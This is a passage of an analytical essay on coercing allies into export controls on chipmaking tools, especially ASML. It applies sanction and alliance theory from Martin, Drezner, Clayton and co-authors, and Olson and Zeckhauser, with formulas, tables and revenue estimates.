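Drezner also thinks that a state that controls a hub does not need multilateral cooperation, because it can coerce alone. This describes the dollar well, but it applies to chipmaking tools only to the extent that foreign toolmakers need American technology. If they can do without it, Washington needs their governments' cooperation.

### Pressing the firm or pressing its government

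*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with the choice between pressing ASML to stop selling to China and pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML, both of which Washington could do. In the paper's model, a powerful state sells an input to a small country and wants that country's firms to give up a rival's technology, which becomes more productive as more firms use it.

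Each firm that gives the technology up makes it less useful to the rest, but ignores that loss when it decides. The powerful state can therefore get firms to give it up one at a time with little pressure. A government would consider the whole loss and resist harder. But pressing the government lets the powerful state use threats to one industry to change what another industry does. If Dutch flower growers needed the American market and ASML needed nothing from America, Washington could threaten the growers and ask The Hague to restrict ASML.

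A firm in this model complies if that costs it less than losing the powerful state's input. For ASML, complying means giving up sales to China, about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. Losing its American light sources would cost it those sales and most of its other revenue until it found replacements, so it has good reason to comply whatever the Dutch government thinks. The United States gains little here from pressuring firms separately, because ASML is the only Dutch maker of lithography machines and knows how its decision will affect the market.

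The model also assumes that a government does not intervene when a foreign power pressures its firms. Clayton and his co-authors acknowledge that this assumption matters for their results. The Dutch government, however, has written its own controls and handled the licences itself.

### Why the last supplier matters most

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines power over a target as the difference between what the target earns with access to the controlled inputs and what it would earn without them. Central to the calculation is a short formula for how much a target is hurt by losing some of its suppliers but not all. The formula follows from a standard model of how buyers choose among suppliers.

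Suppose a Chinese factory buys one kind of machine from several foreign suppliers whose products are similar but not identical. The elasticity of substitution, $s$, measures how readily the factory switches. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to the others, the factory reduces its relative purchases from that supplier by $s$ percent. With $s$ above 1, the cost of a unit of this mixed basket of machines is

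$$P = \left(\sum_k a_k\, p_k^{\,1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-s}}$$

where $p_k$ is the price of supplier $k$ and $a_k$ measures how useful its machines are. Each supplier's share of the factory's spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. If a coalition that accounts for a share $w$ of the spending stops selling, a fraction $1-w$ of the sum remains, and the cost rises by the factor

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}} = (1-w)^{-\frac{1}{s-1}}$$

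The table gives this factor for three elasticities.

| Share the coalition controls | $s = 2$ | $s = 3$ | $s = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 2.51 |

When $s = 3$, a coalition with half the supply raises the factory's costs by 41 percent, a factor of 1.41. If a supplier with another 9 percent of the market joins, the factor rises to 1.56. If the same supplier instead joins a coalition that already has 90 percent, the factor rises from 3.16 to 10, because the target loses nearly all the supply it had left. As the coalition's share $w$ approaches 100 percent, the factor grows without limit.

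Suppose the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each supply a third of some machine and nobody else makes it. If one country stops selling, the target's costs rise to 1.22 times their original level, and if two stop, they rise to 1.73 times. Once the third joins, the target can't buy the machine at any price. Any of the three can be the last to join, and any can undo the embargo by leaving, so even a small follower can ask for a lot in return for joining or staying.

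An early member of an embargo loses sales at once but achieves little until others follow. The United States was in this position from October 2022 until the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023. A follower will hesitate to join if it suspects that another supplier will take its orders. In a related article in *Econometrica*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) suggest that a powerful state that can make joint threats can enforce a bargain when the parties cannot commit to it themselves. Japan might trust the Dutch to keep refusing Chinese orders if it knew that Washington would punish the Dutch for selling.

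The formula also quantifies the contrast critics draw between finance and supply chains. Clayton and his co-authors use an elasticity of 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods and other services. With 90 percent of foreign supply under control, the cost factor is about 19 for finance and 1.6 for the average good. They find that the United States and its allies often provide 80 or 90 percent of the financial services a country buys abroad. An alternative provider with a tenth of the market would free a small or medium-sized country from much of that pressure.

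The average good is a poor guide to lithography, though, because a broad category such as machinery includes narrow products with only one maker. $w$ is already 100 percent for EUV machines. ASML is far ahead of Nikon in immersion machines, which makes Japan the potential hold-out even though its share is small.

### What the cost factor leaves out

The simple formula covers foreign suppliers only. The full model adds domestic ones, and they change the result a great deal. Let $f$ be the foreign share of the factory's spending and $h$ the elasticity between domestic and foreign machines. The cost factor is then

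$$\left[(1-f) + f\,(1-w)^{\frac{h-1}{s-1}}\right]^{-\frac{1}{h-1}}$$

Suppose Chinese machines account for 35 percent of spending, about their share of the tools installed in Chinese factories in 2025, and let $s = 3$ and $h = 1.5$. If the coalition controls 90 percent of foreign supply, costs rise by a factor of 1.95, compared with 3.16 under the simple formula. At 99 percent, the factor is 3.24 instead of 10. Even a complete embargo raises costs only about eightfold. The last foreign supplier still matters, but less than the simple formula implies, and it will matter less each year that Chinese toolmakers gain market share. In lithography, where Chinese machines have barely entered production, the simple formula is still the better approximation.

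Other omissions make the formula understate the damage. It assumes the remaining supplier can fill any order at the old price, but a toolmaker that builds ten machines a year cannot quickly build a hundred. It applies only to rival versions of one kind of machine, and a factory that cannot get any lithography machines cannot use etching machines instead. It also ignores the coalition's control over parts, which may prevent a hold-out from selling machines that contain American components.

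The formula can also overstate the damage, because it leaves out stockpiles and smuggling. A more important problem for a policy of denial is that it measures cost, not quantity. A private company might abandon a project if the price of its machines tripled, but a state that wants the chips badly enough can pay the difference. Beijing has subsidised its chip industry for over a decade, so a coalition that leaves one willing supplier may make China's chips expensive without making them much scarcer.

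Targets and allies also respond to threats before anyone carries them out. In Clayton and his co-authors' simplest model, which concerns payment systems, every country fears pressure from the dominant power and retreats entirely into its own system. All of them end up poorer than they would be without the threat. The dominant power does better if it can commit to using only part of its leverage, because other countries then stay in its network. Farrell and Newman, following Drezner, think American power over networks would erode fastest if allies left, since Western European countries are the most likely to control important hubs or to be able to build alternatives.

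The exemption Washington gave Dutch and Japanese tools in December 2024 was a limit of this sort. A toolmaker that expects to lose the exemption under the MATCH Act has a reason to start replacing its American parts, and each part it replaces reduces Washington's leverage over it.

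## How a leading state recruits reluctant allies

Washington can avoid driving foreign toolmakers away from American parts if allied governments impose their own restrictions on those firms. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, the political scientist Lisa Martin (1993) explains how a leading state gets governments to do this. She notes that one state usually organises a sanction while the others would rather free-ride, benefiting from whatever it achieves and leaving the cost to the organiser. The leading state responds by tying the sanction to something else the follower cares about. It can threaten a tariff, for example, or offer a side payment such as aid or market access, but the follower has to believe the threat or promise for it to work.

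### Martin's three games

Martin (1992), in *Coercive cooperation*, models the problem as a game in which two governments each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to impose an embargo or keep trading. According to Walentek's *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, a working paper on why states impose sanctions together, Martin distinguishes three games, called coincidence, coadjustment and coercion. The table gives one ranking of outcomes that fits each game, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the leading state's ranking first.

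| Outcome | Coincidence | Coadjustment | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both embargo | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Only the leading state embargoes | 3, 2 | 1, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Only the follower embargoes | 2, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Neither embargoes | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |

In coincidence, each government wants an embargo regardless of what the other does, so neither needs persuading. Coadjustment is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both governments prefer a joint embargo to none, but each does best if it trades while the other abstains, so both keep trading. An institution that monitors promises can help, because each government wants the other to stop trading.

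The leading state would rather embargo alone than not at all, while the follower would rather keep trading whether or not the leading state embargoes. Without a threat or side payment to change the follower's payoffs, the leading state embargoes alone, which is the outcome the follower likes best. Monitoring can't change that, because the follower has made no promise and doesn't want one from the leading state. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, calls this a suasion game and gives the example of NATO, in which the United States was so much stronger than its allies that it paid a disproportionate share of the cost of defence.

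### What makes a threat believable

Suppose Washington threatens to penalise an ally and the ally refuses to join anyway. Washington must now choose between two costs. Imposing the penalty costs it $c$, for instance in lost trade. Backing down costs it $a$, the embarrassment at home and abroad of having bluffed, which political scientists call an audience cost. It carries out the threat only if

$$a > c$$

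An ally that knows both $a$ and $c$ can work this out beforehand. If $a$ is larger, the ally joins and Washington doesn't have to impose the penalty. If $c$ is larger, the ally refuses and Washington drops the matter. Nobody carries out a threat in this version of the game, but Martin notes that this changes when governments are unsure of each other's costs.

An unsure ally has to guess. Let $q$ be the probability it puts on the penalty, $T$ the damage the penalty would do, and $G$ what it gains by staying out. It joins if

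$$q \cdot T > G$$

If staying out of the embargo is worth €400 million to an ally and the penalty would cost it €1 billion, the ally joins only if it thinks the penalty is more than 40 percent likely. If it thinks the likelihood is only 30 percent, Washington would need to threaten a penalty of more than €1.33 billion. But a larger penalty usually costs more to impose, so the ally is less likely to believe the threat.

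Side payments raise a similar problem. If the follower has to restrict its firms before it receives the benefit, the leading state may be tempted to withhold it. The follower therefore needs a reason to think that breaking the promise would hurt the leading state.

Martin identifies two ways for a leading state to raise $a$. The first is to adopt sanctions that are expensive for itself. A president whose sanctions have already cost American companies billions will look foolish if foreign competitors take their orders, so he has more to lose by dropping a threat against those competitors' governments. The second is to work through an international institution, where breaking a commitment would damage the leading state's other dealings with the same members.

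### The evidence from 99 cases

Martin tested this on 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945, which other researchers had graded by how much help the leading state received. She found more cooperation where the leading state had adopted costly measures and where an international institution was involved. She also counted the countries that joined and found signs of contagion, with governments more likely to join when others did. Contagion makes the exact size of a coalition hard to predict, and the margins of error around her predictions are all wide enough to include just one country.

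The measure of cost is indirect because it records how expensive the sanctions were for the leading state, and nobody can observe the embarrassment that backing down would have caused. The data also omit cases in which every government waited for another to take the lead, because no sanctions followed.

A later study, Drezner's (2000) *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, casts doubt on the finding about costs. It includes a similar regression on 115 cases, some from before 1945, and finds no link between the leading state's costs and the cooperation it received. The estimate is slightly negative and well within the range of chance. Drezner measured costs as a share of national income instead of using the rough scale in his data source, and he used different control variables, so his result doesn't refute Martin's. But a finding that depends on such choices supports her theory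 less strongly than it appears to from her figures alone.

Drezner also questions the order of events behind the finding about institutions. Martin assumes an institution gives its support before governments decide whether to join. Drezner points out that a leading state must first lobby those same governments to win the institution's support. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect governments that were already willing to join.

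Martin also studied four episodes in detail: American sanctions on Latin American governments over human rights, Western controls on technology for the Soviet Union, Britain's sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War, and the American attempt to stop a Soviet gas pipeline. The last two both took place in 1982 but ended very differently. Britain sent a fleet to the South Atlantic and took its case to the European Community, which banned imports from Argentina within two weeks of the invasion. Italy and Ireland dropped out in May, but the other members kept the ban.

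### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The Soviet Union was building a pipeline about 4,500 kilometres long to carry Siberian gas towards Western Europe. European banks lent the money, and European firms, short of work in a recession, had contracts to supply pipes, turbines and compressors. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and barred American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European governments disliked martial law in Poland but would not give up the pipeline.

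In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The extension applied to several European manufacturers that were building turbines to a General Electric design. France ordered the local subsidiary of an American company, Dresser, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade to forbid several firms to comply. The United States cut off firms that shipped, then within weeks narrowed the penalty to oil and gas goods. In November Reagan lifted the sanctions, citing an agreement among the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied having agreed to anything. The pipeline opened in 1984.

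Reagan had threatened his NATO allies with a trade war, according to Drezner, but they had good reason to doubt that he would start one. American companies were losing business to foreign rivals. Caterpillar, for example, lost an order for pipelaying machines to the Japanese firm Komatsu. Martin notes that companies lobbied Congress heavily for weaker sanctions and that members introduced bills to end them. A Congress unhappy with the existing sanctions was unlikely to support a trade war with Europe, so in Martin's terms $c$ was visibly high.

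American grain sales made matters worse. In April 1981, Reagan had lifted an earlier embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, as he had promised farmers. During the pipeline dispute, he offered Moscow another year of sales. His officials argued that buying grain used up Soviet foreign currency, while selling gas would earn it. Europeans thought Reagan was protecting American exporters while asking Europe to sacrifice its own.

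The episode fits Martin's theory well on the main point, since the allies did not believe the threat and did not give in. It fits the simplest version of her model less well. In that version, a leading state does nothing if its threat isn't credible, but Washington penalised several firms before it retreated. The governments evidently misjudged each other for a time.

### Does it help to have allies?

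Martin assumed that sanctions without allies would probably fail, but Drezner found that the statistics then available did not support this. Using cases from 1914 to 1990, he showed that leading states usually act with little or no help, and that sanctions hurt the target more when the leading state gets more help.

| Cooperation with the leading state | Cases | Share of cases | Share of target's trade affected | Cost to target (% of national income) |
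|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 55.5% | 18.0% | 1.03 |
| Minor | 24 | 21.8% | 20.3% | 1.94 |
| Modest | 15 | 13.6% | 38.2% | 2.08 |
| Significant | 10 | 9.1% | 56.2% | 3.59 |

Yet earlier studies had found that targets gave in no more often, and perhaps less often, when cooperation was high. Drezner considered three explanations.

Drezner found no significant link between cooperation and territorial disputes, hostile relations, or longer sanctions. If leading states sought allies mainly in disputes that neither side is willing to lose, cooperation should be more common in all three cases.

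Another possibility was that allies can agree only on a simple principle, which leaves no room for a deal with the target. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave all of Kuwait except two strategic islands, but the coalition had united around Kuwait's sovereignty and so had to refuse the offer regardless of its merits. Across all the cases, however, appeals to sovereignty neither lengthened sanctions nor brought significantly more support from institutions.

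Drezner favours the explanation that coalitions are hard to hold together. Private firms may smuggle, or governments may backslide by joining and later resuming trade. The evidence points to backsliding, because the target's costs rose with cooperation, and large-scale smuggling should have prevented that. A target that expects governments to backslide has a reason to wait for them to do so.

His example is the grain embargo that President Carter announced in January 1980 and Reagan later lifted. Eight days after the announcement, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit the embargo. A few days later, Moscow offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina withdrew its promise. Australia and Canada then raised their sales too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and the United States was left enforcing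 an embargo that mainly hurt its own farmers.

Drezner argues that an international organisation can prevent this. It can pay wavering members, reassure each that the others are holding firm, and give ministers an excuse to resist their exporters. He tested the claim with a regression that predicts the size of the target's concessions. Leaving out the control variables, the result is

$$\text{index} = -0.594\,C - 1.396\,I + 0.915\,(C \times I)$$

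where $C$ is the level of cooperation, from 1 for none to 4 for significant, and $I$ is 1 if an international organisation backs the sanctions and 0 if not. A higher index means that larger concessions are more likely. The next table compares each combination with a state that acts alone and has no such backing.

| Cooperation | Without an organisation | With an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.48 |
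| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

Without an organisation's backing, each step up in cooperation makes concessions less likely. Drezner concludes that such a coalition is worse than acting alone: "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one." With that backing, cooperation helps, but the advantage over acting alone is small and appears only at the two higher levels. The advantage is also uncertain, because the −1.396 estimate could easily be due to chance, an organisation backed the sanctions in only 24 episodes, and only ten cases in the data set had significant cooperation.

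Newer data have removed much of the puzzle. The TIES dataset covers 1,412 sanctions and threats of sanctions from 1945 to 2005, more than ten times as many cases as Drezner had. In the 1,325 cases with a clear leading state, multilateral efforts succeeded 56 percent of the time and unilateral ones 35 percent. Walentek cites work by Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan, who found in an earlier version of the data that an organisation matters most when the coalition makes several demands at once. Drezner's general warning against coalitions without an organisation therefore looks too strong, though his account of how a coalition unravels does not depend on that warning.

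### From concessions to denied chips

Both researchers studied sanctions that were mostly meant to change a target's policy. Martin's theory also applies fairly easily to denial, because it is about why a follower joins, and a follower loses the same sales whatever the sanctions are for. One of her four detailed cases, the technology controls on the Soviet Union, was largely a policy of denial.

Drezner's main result applies less well to the chip controls, because it predicts concessions and the chip controls are not meant to win any. His figures on the target's costs are more relevant to a coalition that aims to deny goods. Those costs rose with cooperation, and an organisation's support made no significant difference to them. In cases with significant cooperation, the target lost 3.27 percent of its national income without an organisation and 3.73 percent with one. An informal coalition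 should therefore be better for denial than none, while it lasts. However, these figures measure economic damage, not how many of the withheld goods the target still obtained.

Backsliding by an ally could do more harm when an embargo aims to deny the target a technology than when it aims to change the target's policy. If an ally resumes selling chipmaking machines, even briefly, the target keeps the machines it bought, whereas in a policy dispute the other states can still put pressure on the target in other ways.

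Informal coalitions need not collapse quickly. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 rest on an unpublished understanding with no formal institution, the kind of arrangement Drezner trusts least. The Dutch have since tightened their controls, and the arrangement has outlasted the grain coalition, which held for only a few months. But the two cases differ because many countries could sell grain to Moscow, while few companies could take ASML's orders.

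### Reputation

An ally deciding whether to join also looks at how the leading state has behaved before. Walentek turns this into a simple condition. Suppose a joint embargo brings each government a benefit $b$ and costs it $c$, now meaning its lost trade. A government that free-rides gets $b$ without paying, but its partner then refuses to cooperate again. If $w$ is the probability that the two will face a similar decision again, cooperating every time is worth $(b-c)/(1-w)$ and cheating is worth $b$ once. Cooperation pays if

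$$w \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

If joining brings a loss of 60 and a gain of 100, the governments must expect at least a 60 percent chance of meeting again. The same condition holds for reputation if $w$, the probability of meeting again, becomes the probability that a new partner knows how a government treated others. A state can then find allies it has never worked with.

Walentek tested both ideas on the TIES data. States were more likely to lead a coalition if they had a record of standing by their sanctions or had belonged for longer to the organisation coordinating it. In further analysis, long membership mainly helped states with a weak record, so a good record seems to be enough by itself.

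The model describes Martin's coadjustment game, in which all the governments want the embargo, so it only partly fits a reluctant toolmaking country. Its measure of reputation is an average of how firmly a state acted towards targets in its last few episodes, but a Dutch minister also has to consider whether Washington keeps its promises to allies and carries out its threats against them. A government's record can differ across these three things.

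Washington's record on Chinese technology was mixed well before 2022. In April 2018 it barred the telecoms company ZTE from buying American components, which nearly put ZTE out of business. President Trump then discussed the ban with Xi Jinping, and by July Washington had lifted it in exchange for a fine and new management. The measures against Huawei, which began a year later, lasted and became stricter.

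### October 2022 as a signal

The October 2022 controls were costly for American companies. Lam Research, one of the largest American toolmakers, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales in 2023, more than a tenth of its yearly revenue. A government that only wanted to look tough on China could have chosen cheaper measures. Less than four months after the controls began, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict their own toolmakers, much as Martin's theory would predict.

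But acting first also weakened Washington's bargaining position, because it could no longer tell the Dutch and Japanese that there would be no controls unless they joined. Both could now free-ride, the outcome a follower most prefers in the coercion game. The signal was useful mainly because it made a further step believable, since Washington was unlikely to let foreign firms profit for long from a sacrifice it had imposed on its own firms.

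The timing alone can't show that the signal persuaded anyone. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, credits persistent diplomacy, detailed technical consultations and a clear security case. She adds that the Biden administration had built goodwill in Europe and Japan, partly by working closely with them on sanctions against Russia. That cooperation also fits Walentek's condition, since the same governments had just worked together and would need each other again.

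The earlier Dutch decision on EUV also complicates the case for costly signals. In 2019 the Dutch government held back an EUV machine even though American toolmakers had given up little comparable business in China. It may have needed less persuasion because the request affected only one order, while the 2023 controls affected regular trade. If so, a leading state needs to show its own sacrifice only when it asks allies to give up substantial business.

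Washington's main offer was to let allied governments control their own firms' exports, as the December 2024 exemption did for Dutch and Japanese tools. Its threat was to control those exports itself. In the summer of 2024, American officials told the Dutch and Japanese governments that they might apply the foreign direct product rule to ASML and Tokyo Electron if the two companies kept supplying advanced technology to China. That September, the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for two more immersion lithography models.

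This looks like a threat that worked, because the ally moved and Washington did not have to act. But the Dutch had another motive, since their licence requirement took decisions about both models back from Washington. The allies also did not give Washington everything it wanted. Kilcrease notes that they never barred their own citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories. The full threat was also hard to believe, because carrying it out would have harmed American chipmakers. The MATCH Act would make it more credible by leaving the president less room to back down.

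### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to stay within the limits Washington set in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale to China by requiring a licence. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip's Chinese sales. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

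In December 2025 Trump went much further and said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. As US rules measure it, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and over three times the 2023 limit. In January 2026 BIS changed its rules to review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, and it capped Nvidia's H200 shipments to China at half the number sold in the United States.

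To an ally, this looks much like Reagan's grain sales, because the United States again resumed its own sales while asking allies to keep restricting theirs. This time it also took a share of the revenue, which makes it harder to present the licences as purely a security judgement. In Martin's terms, Washington reduced the sacrifice that had made its earlier demands believable. It approved H20 sales three months after banning them, and the ban on ZTE had lasted about as long. An ally with a reluctant toolmaker could reasonably wonder whether the next American control would remain in place after the next summit.

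In Drezner's theory, a follower gives way first, and the leading state retreats when it finds itself alone. Here the leading state relaxed the controls on its own product first, while the Dutch kept theirs.

In the administration's defense, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. Huawei would then gain revenue and experience, and Chinese programmers would write their software for its chips. Washington still withholds Nvidia's newest chips from China. On their view, selling chips a generation or more behind the best keeps China dependent and earns Nvidia profits that it spends on staying ahead.

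Washington can also use this argument to explain to its allies why it is consistent to sell China chips but withhold lithography machines. A buyer of chips will need better ones in a few years, whereas a lithography machine helps China stop buying chips altogether. Some allied companies even gain from H200 sales, because TSMC makes the processor and SK Hynix supplies memory for it. Washington forbids the sale of such memory to China by itself but allows it inside an approved H200.

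This is a better argument than Reagan's officials had for grain, but it shares the weakness that the country making it decides which goods are harmless and chooses its own exports. It also requires Chinese companies to become dependent, which Beijing's response to the H20 suggests it will try to prevent. If the sales add a great deal to China's computing power, they reduce the benefit an ally gets from withholding machines, regardless of their effect on Huawei's market share.

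American promises have probably lost more credibility than American threats. An ally can infer little from the H200 decision about whether Washington would punish it for refusing to cooperate, and the tariffs that Trump imposed on Japan and the European Union in 2025 make such punishment easier to believe. But a government that has seen Washington reopen settled trade terms and reverse its own export controls has less reason to count on an American promise. This pushes Washington towards threats, even where a side payment would have secured the same restriction with less resentment.

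## What each ally pays, and who free-rides

Whether an ally needs a payment or a threat depends on what it gains from the embargo and what it gives up. American politicians say the allies gain a great deal and give up too little. Economists have studied the same complaint about NATO since the 1960s, and their explanation has little to do with allies behaving badly.

### Why large allies pay more

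*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats defence as a public good. It is hard to exclude people who don't pay for such a good, and one more user takes little or nothing away from the others. An army that deters an attack on NATO protects Luxembourg whether or not Luxembourg helped pay for it. Similarly, every country that fears China's armed forces benefits if China has fewer advanced chips.

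Each ally buys defence until another unit is worth only as much to it as the unit costs, ignoring its value to the others. Suppose a unit costs 6. When the alliance already has $Q$ units, a large country values one more at $16 - Q$, and a country half its size values it half as much. On their own, the large country would buy 10 units and the small one 4. As allies, the large country still buys 10 and the small one buys none, because another unit is now worth only 3 to it. The large country pays the whole cost and gets two-thirds of the benefit.

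The alliance also ends up with too little defence. The best amount for the two together is where their combined valuation equals the cost:

$$(16 - Q) + \left(8 - \tfrac{Q}{2}\right) = 6, \quad \text{so } Q = 12$$

Neither country will pay for the last two units, since each would bear the full cost of a benefit it shares.

In practice, allies usually contribute something. Free protection makes a small country richer, and the country spends part of the gain on its own defence. In a major war, it may not cut back at all. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces grew.

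Olson and Zeckhauser compared 14 NATO members in 1964 and found that larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence, from 9 percent in the United States to 1.7 percent in Luxembourg. The rank correlation was 0.49, which is statistically significant but depends heavily on which countries are included. In their data, it falls to 0.36 and is no longer significant if the United States, whose forces also had commitments in Asia, is excluded. It rises to 0.73 if only Portugal is excluded. Portugal had one of the smallest economies and spent the second-highest share of its income on defence, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO.

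Their best evidence comes from shared depots and pipelines. NATO members paid for these by negotiated percentages, so no country bore the full cost of an extra pipeline. Smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income (the correlation between the size of the economy and the share paid was −0.54). Governments that spent little on their armies paid readily when others shared the cost. Most of the depots were in smaller European member countries, which later owned them, so part of the difference reflects local benefits.

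The pattern also appeared outside NATO. Among 97 United Nations members, larger economies came closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, while the results for foreign aid were mixed. Zeckhauser later pointed to the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, in which Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts to keep the price high. OPEC resembles an embargo more closely than NATO does, because its members also contribute by withholding sales.

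Critics doubted how much the label "free rider" explains. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* notes that the term's meaning was still in doubt more than twenty years after the original article. An ally may contribute little because it gains little, or because it gains a lot and lets others pay, and spending figures alone cannot show which.

### Private gains and private losses

As Portugal's war shows, the simple model leaves out the private benefits that a country often gets from its alliance spending, alongside the benefits it shares with its allies. Later economists called this combination joint products. The larger the private benefits, the less a country cuts its own spending when its allies spend more. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that some suspicion among allies can be useful, because members who distrust each other have their own reasons to arm.

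The chip controls also have private benefits. A Dutch licence requirement keeps decisions about ASML in The Hague. South Korea's memory makers gain if their Chinese rivals, CXMT and YMTC, cannot get good machines, but memory buyers may lose. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that cutting the two firms off from ASML's machines and engineers would raise memory prices during a shortage, including for American data centres and electronics makers.

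A toolmaking country that stays out of an embargo can win the orders its allies have turned down, which makes cooperation harder. Military alliances don't have this problem, since a NATO member did not win Soviet business by spending little on its army.

### When one supplier can undo the embargo

In the NATO model, contributions add up. If Belgium fails to provide a division, the United States can send one of its own. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different case, an island whose residents each build the stretch of sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere is useless. If $x_i$ is the contribution of member $i$, the two cases are

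$$Q_{\text{sum}} = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \qquad Q_{\text{weakest link}} = \min(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

Denying China a machine that several countries can make is close to the weakest-link case, because stricter American controls cannot make up for the orders that Tokyo Electron accepts. The match is imperfect because the remaining seller may have a worse product or too little capacity.

Nobody can free-ride on a pure weakest-link good, because an ally that keeps selling destroys the benefit for everyone, including itself. But an ally may still refuse to join if the benefit is worth less to it than the lost sales.

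Suppose an embargo achieves nothing unless a leading state and two followers all join. The leading state gains 60 and pays 20. Each follower gains 10 and pays 15.

| | Gain | Cost | Net result | After payments of 5 to each follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 60 | 20 | +40 | +30 |
| Each follower | 10 | 15 | −5 | 0 |
| All three | 80 | 50 | +30 | +30 |

The three states together gain 30, but each follower loses 5 and stays out unless it receives at least 5. The leading state can pay both followers and keep up to 30.

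The leading state may have to pay much more. If one follower settles for 5, the leading state still expects to be 35 ahead, and the other follower can demand nearly all of that 35 because the embargo fails without it. If each member's participation instead produced a third of the benefit, one follower would be worth only 20 to the leading state and could not demand more than that.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought small allies usually have the better bargaining position, partly because a large ally gains little by pressing a small one that can contribute only a little. When a small ally controls a chokepoint, its contribution is decisive, so the leading state has more reason to press it hard.

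The bargain fails if the followers doubt the payment. A follower that thinks it has a chance $p$ of receiving the promised sum $t$ joins only if

$$10 - 15 + p \cdot t \geq 0$$

A promise of 5 is enough to bring a follower in only if the follower is certain it will be kept. If the follower sees only a 50 percent chance of that, the promise has to be 10. The leading state can sensibly promise the two followers at most 20 each, so if both put the chance below 25 percent, no equal promise will bring them in, and all three states lose an embargo worth 30.

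Doubts about the other follower make this worse, because a government that restricts its firms loses the sales even if the embargo then collapses. With even odds of being paid and an 80 percent chance that the other follower joins, each would need a promise of 14. Paying in advance only shifts the risk to the payer, since a follower could take the money and resume selling. Yearly payments would suit both sides better, because either could stop when the other did.

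The leading state could also threaten each follower with a penalty larger than 5. If the threat works and costs nothing to make, the leading state keeps 40 and each follower loses 5. The total is still 30, so the embargo is worthwhile either way, and the choice between paying and threatening determines who bears its cost.

### What ASML sells to China

Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, puts China at nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, while ASML expects about a fifth for 2026.

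The percentages differ partly because they measure different things. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives total sales of €32.7 billion, of which €24.5 billion came from machines and the rest from servicing and upgrades. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) describes China's 33 percent as a share of total sales, but Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* describes it as a share of machine sales only. *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* reports a Bank of America estimate that supports Zacks, with China at about 29 percent of total sales. That would be about €9.5 billion, with €8.1 billion from machines and €1.4 billion from servicing and upgrades. Such a small share of servicing income is plausible because China has no EUV machines.

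The rest of the difference comes from growth elsewhere. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). A fifth of that is about €8.9 billion, so sales to China have fallen by only about 6 percent, even though China's share of total sales has fallen by roughly nine percentage points.

ASML's forecasts for China have been wrong before. In December 2024 it expected China to provide around a fifth of its 2025 sales (Fortune, 2024), and by July 2025 it had raised that to about a quarter. Chinese orders also arrive unevenly, and TrendForce notes a jump from 27 percent in one quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the next. ASML repeated the figure for 2026 in October, with most of the year over, so it should be more reliable.

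### What the MATCH Act would cost ASML

JP Morgan estimated in late November 2026 that the bill would cut ASML's revenue by about 10 percent and its earnings per share by about 12 percent (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). The revenue estimate is for 2028 and is relative to what ASML would otherwise earn that year (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Analisten*). In the bank's worst case, ASML would lose half its revenue from servicing immersion machines in China, and Chinese demand for its less advanced equipment would fall by a third.

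Other estimates vary with their assumptions. Bank of America estimates that a complete ban on immersion machines and servicing would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, before any new sales elsewhere. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) cites a Dutch newspaper's estimate of up to $9 billion, which would be most of what ASML now sells to China. JP Morgan's estimate of 10 percent, applied to 2026 sales, would be about €4.5 billion, or half of what ASML now sells to China.

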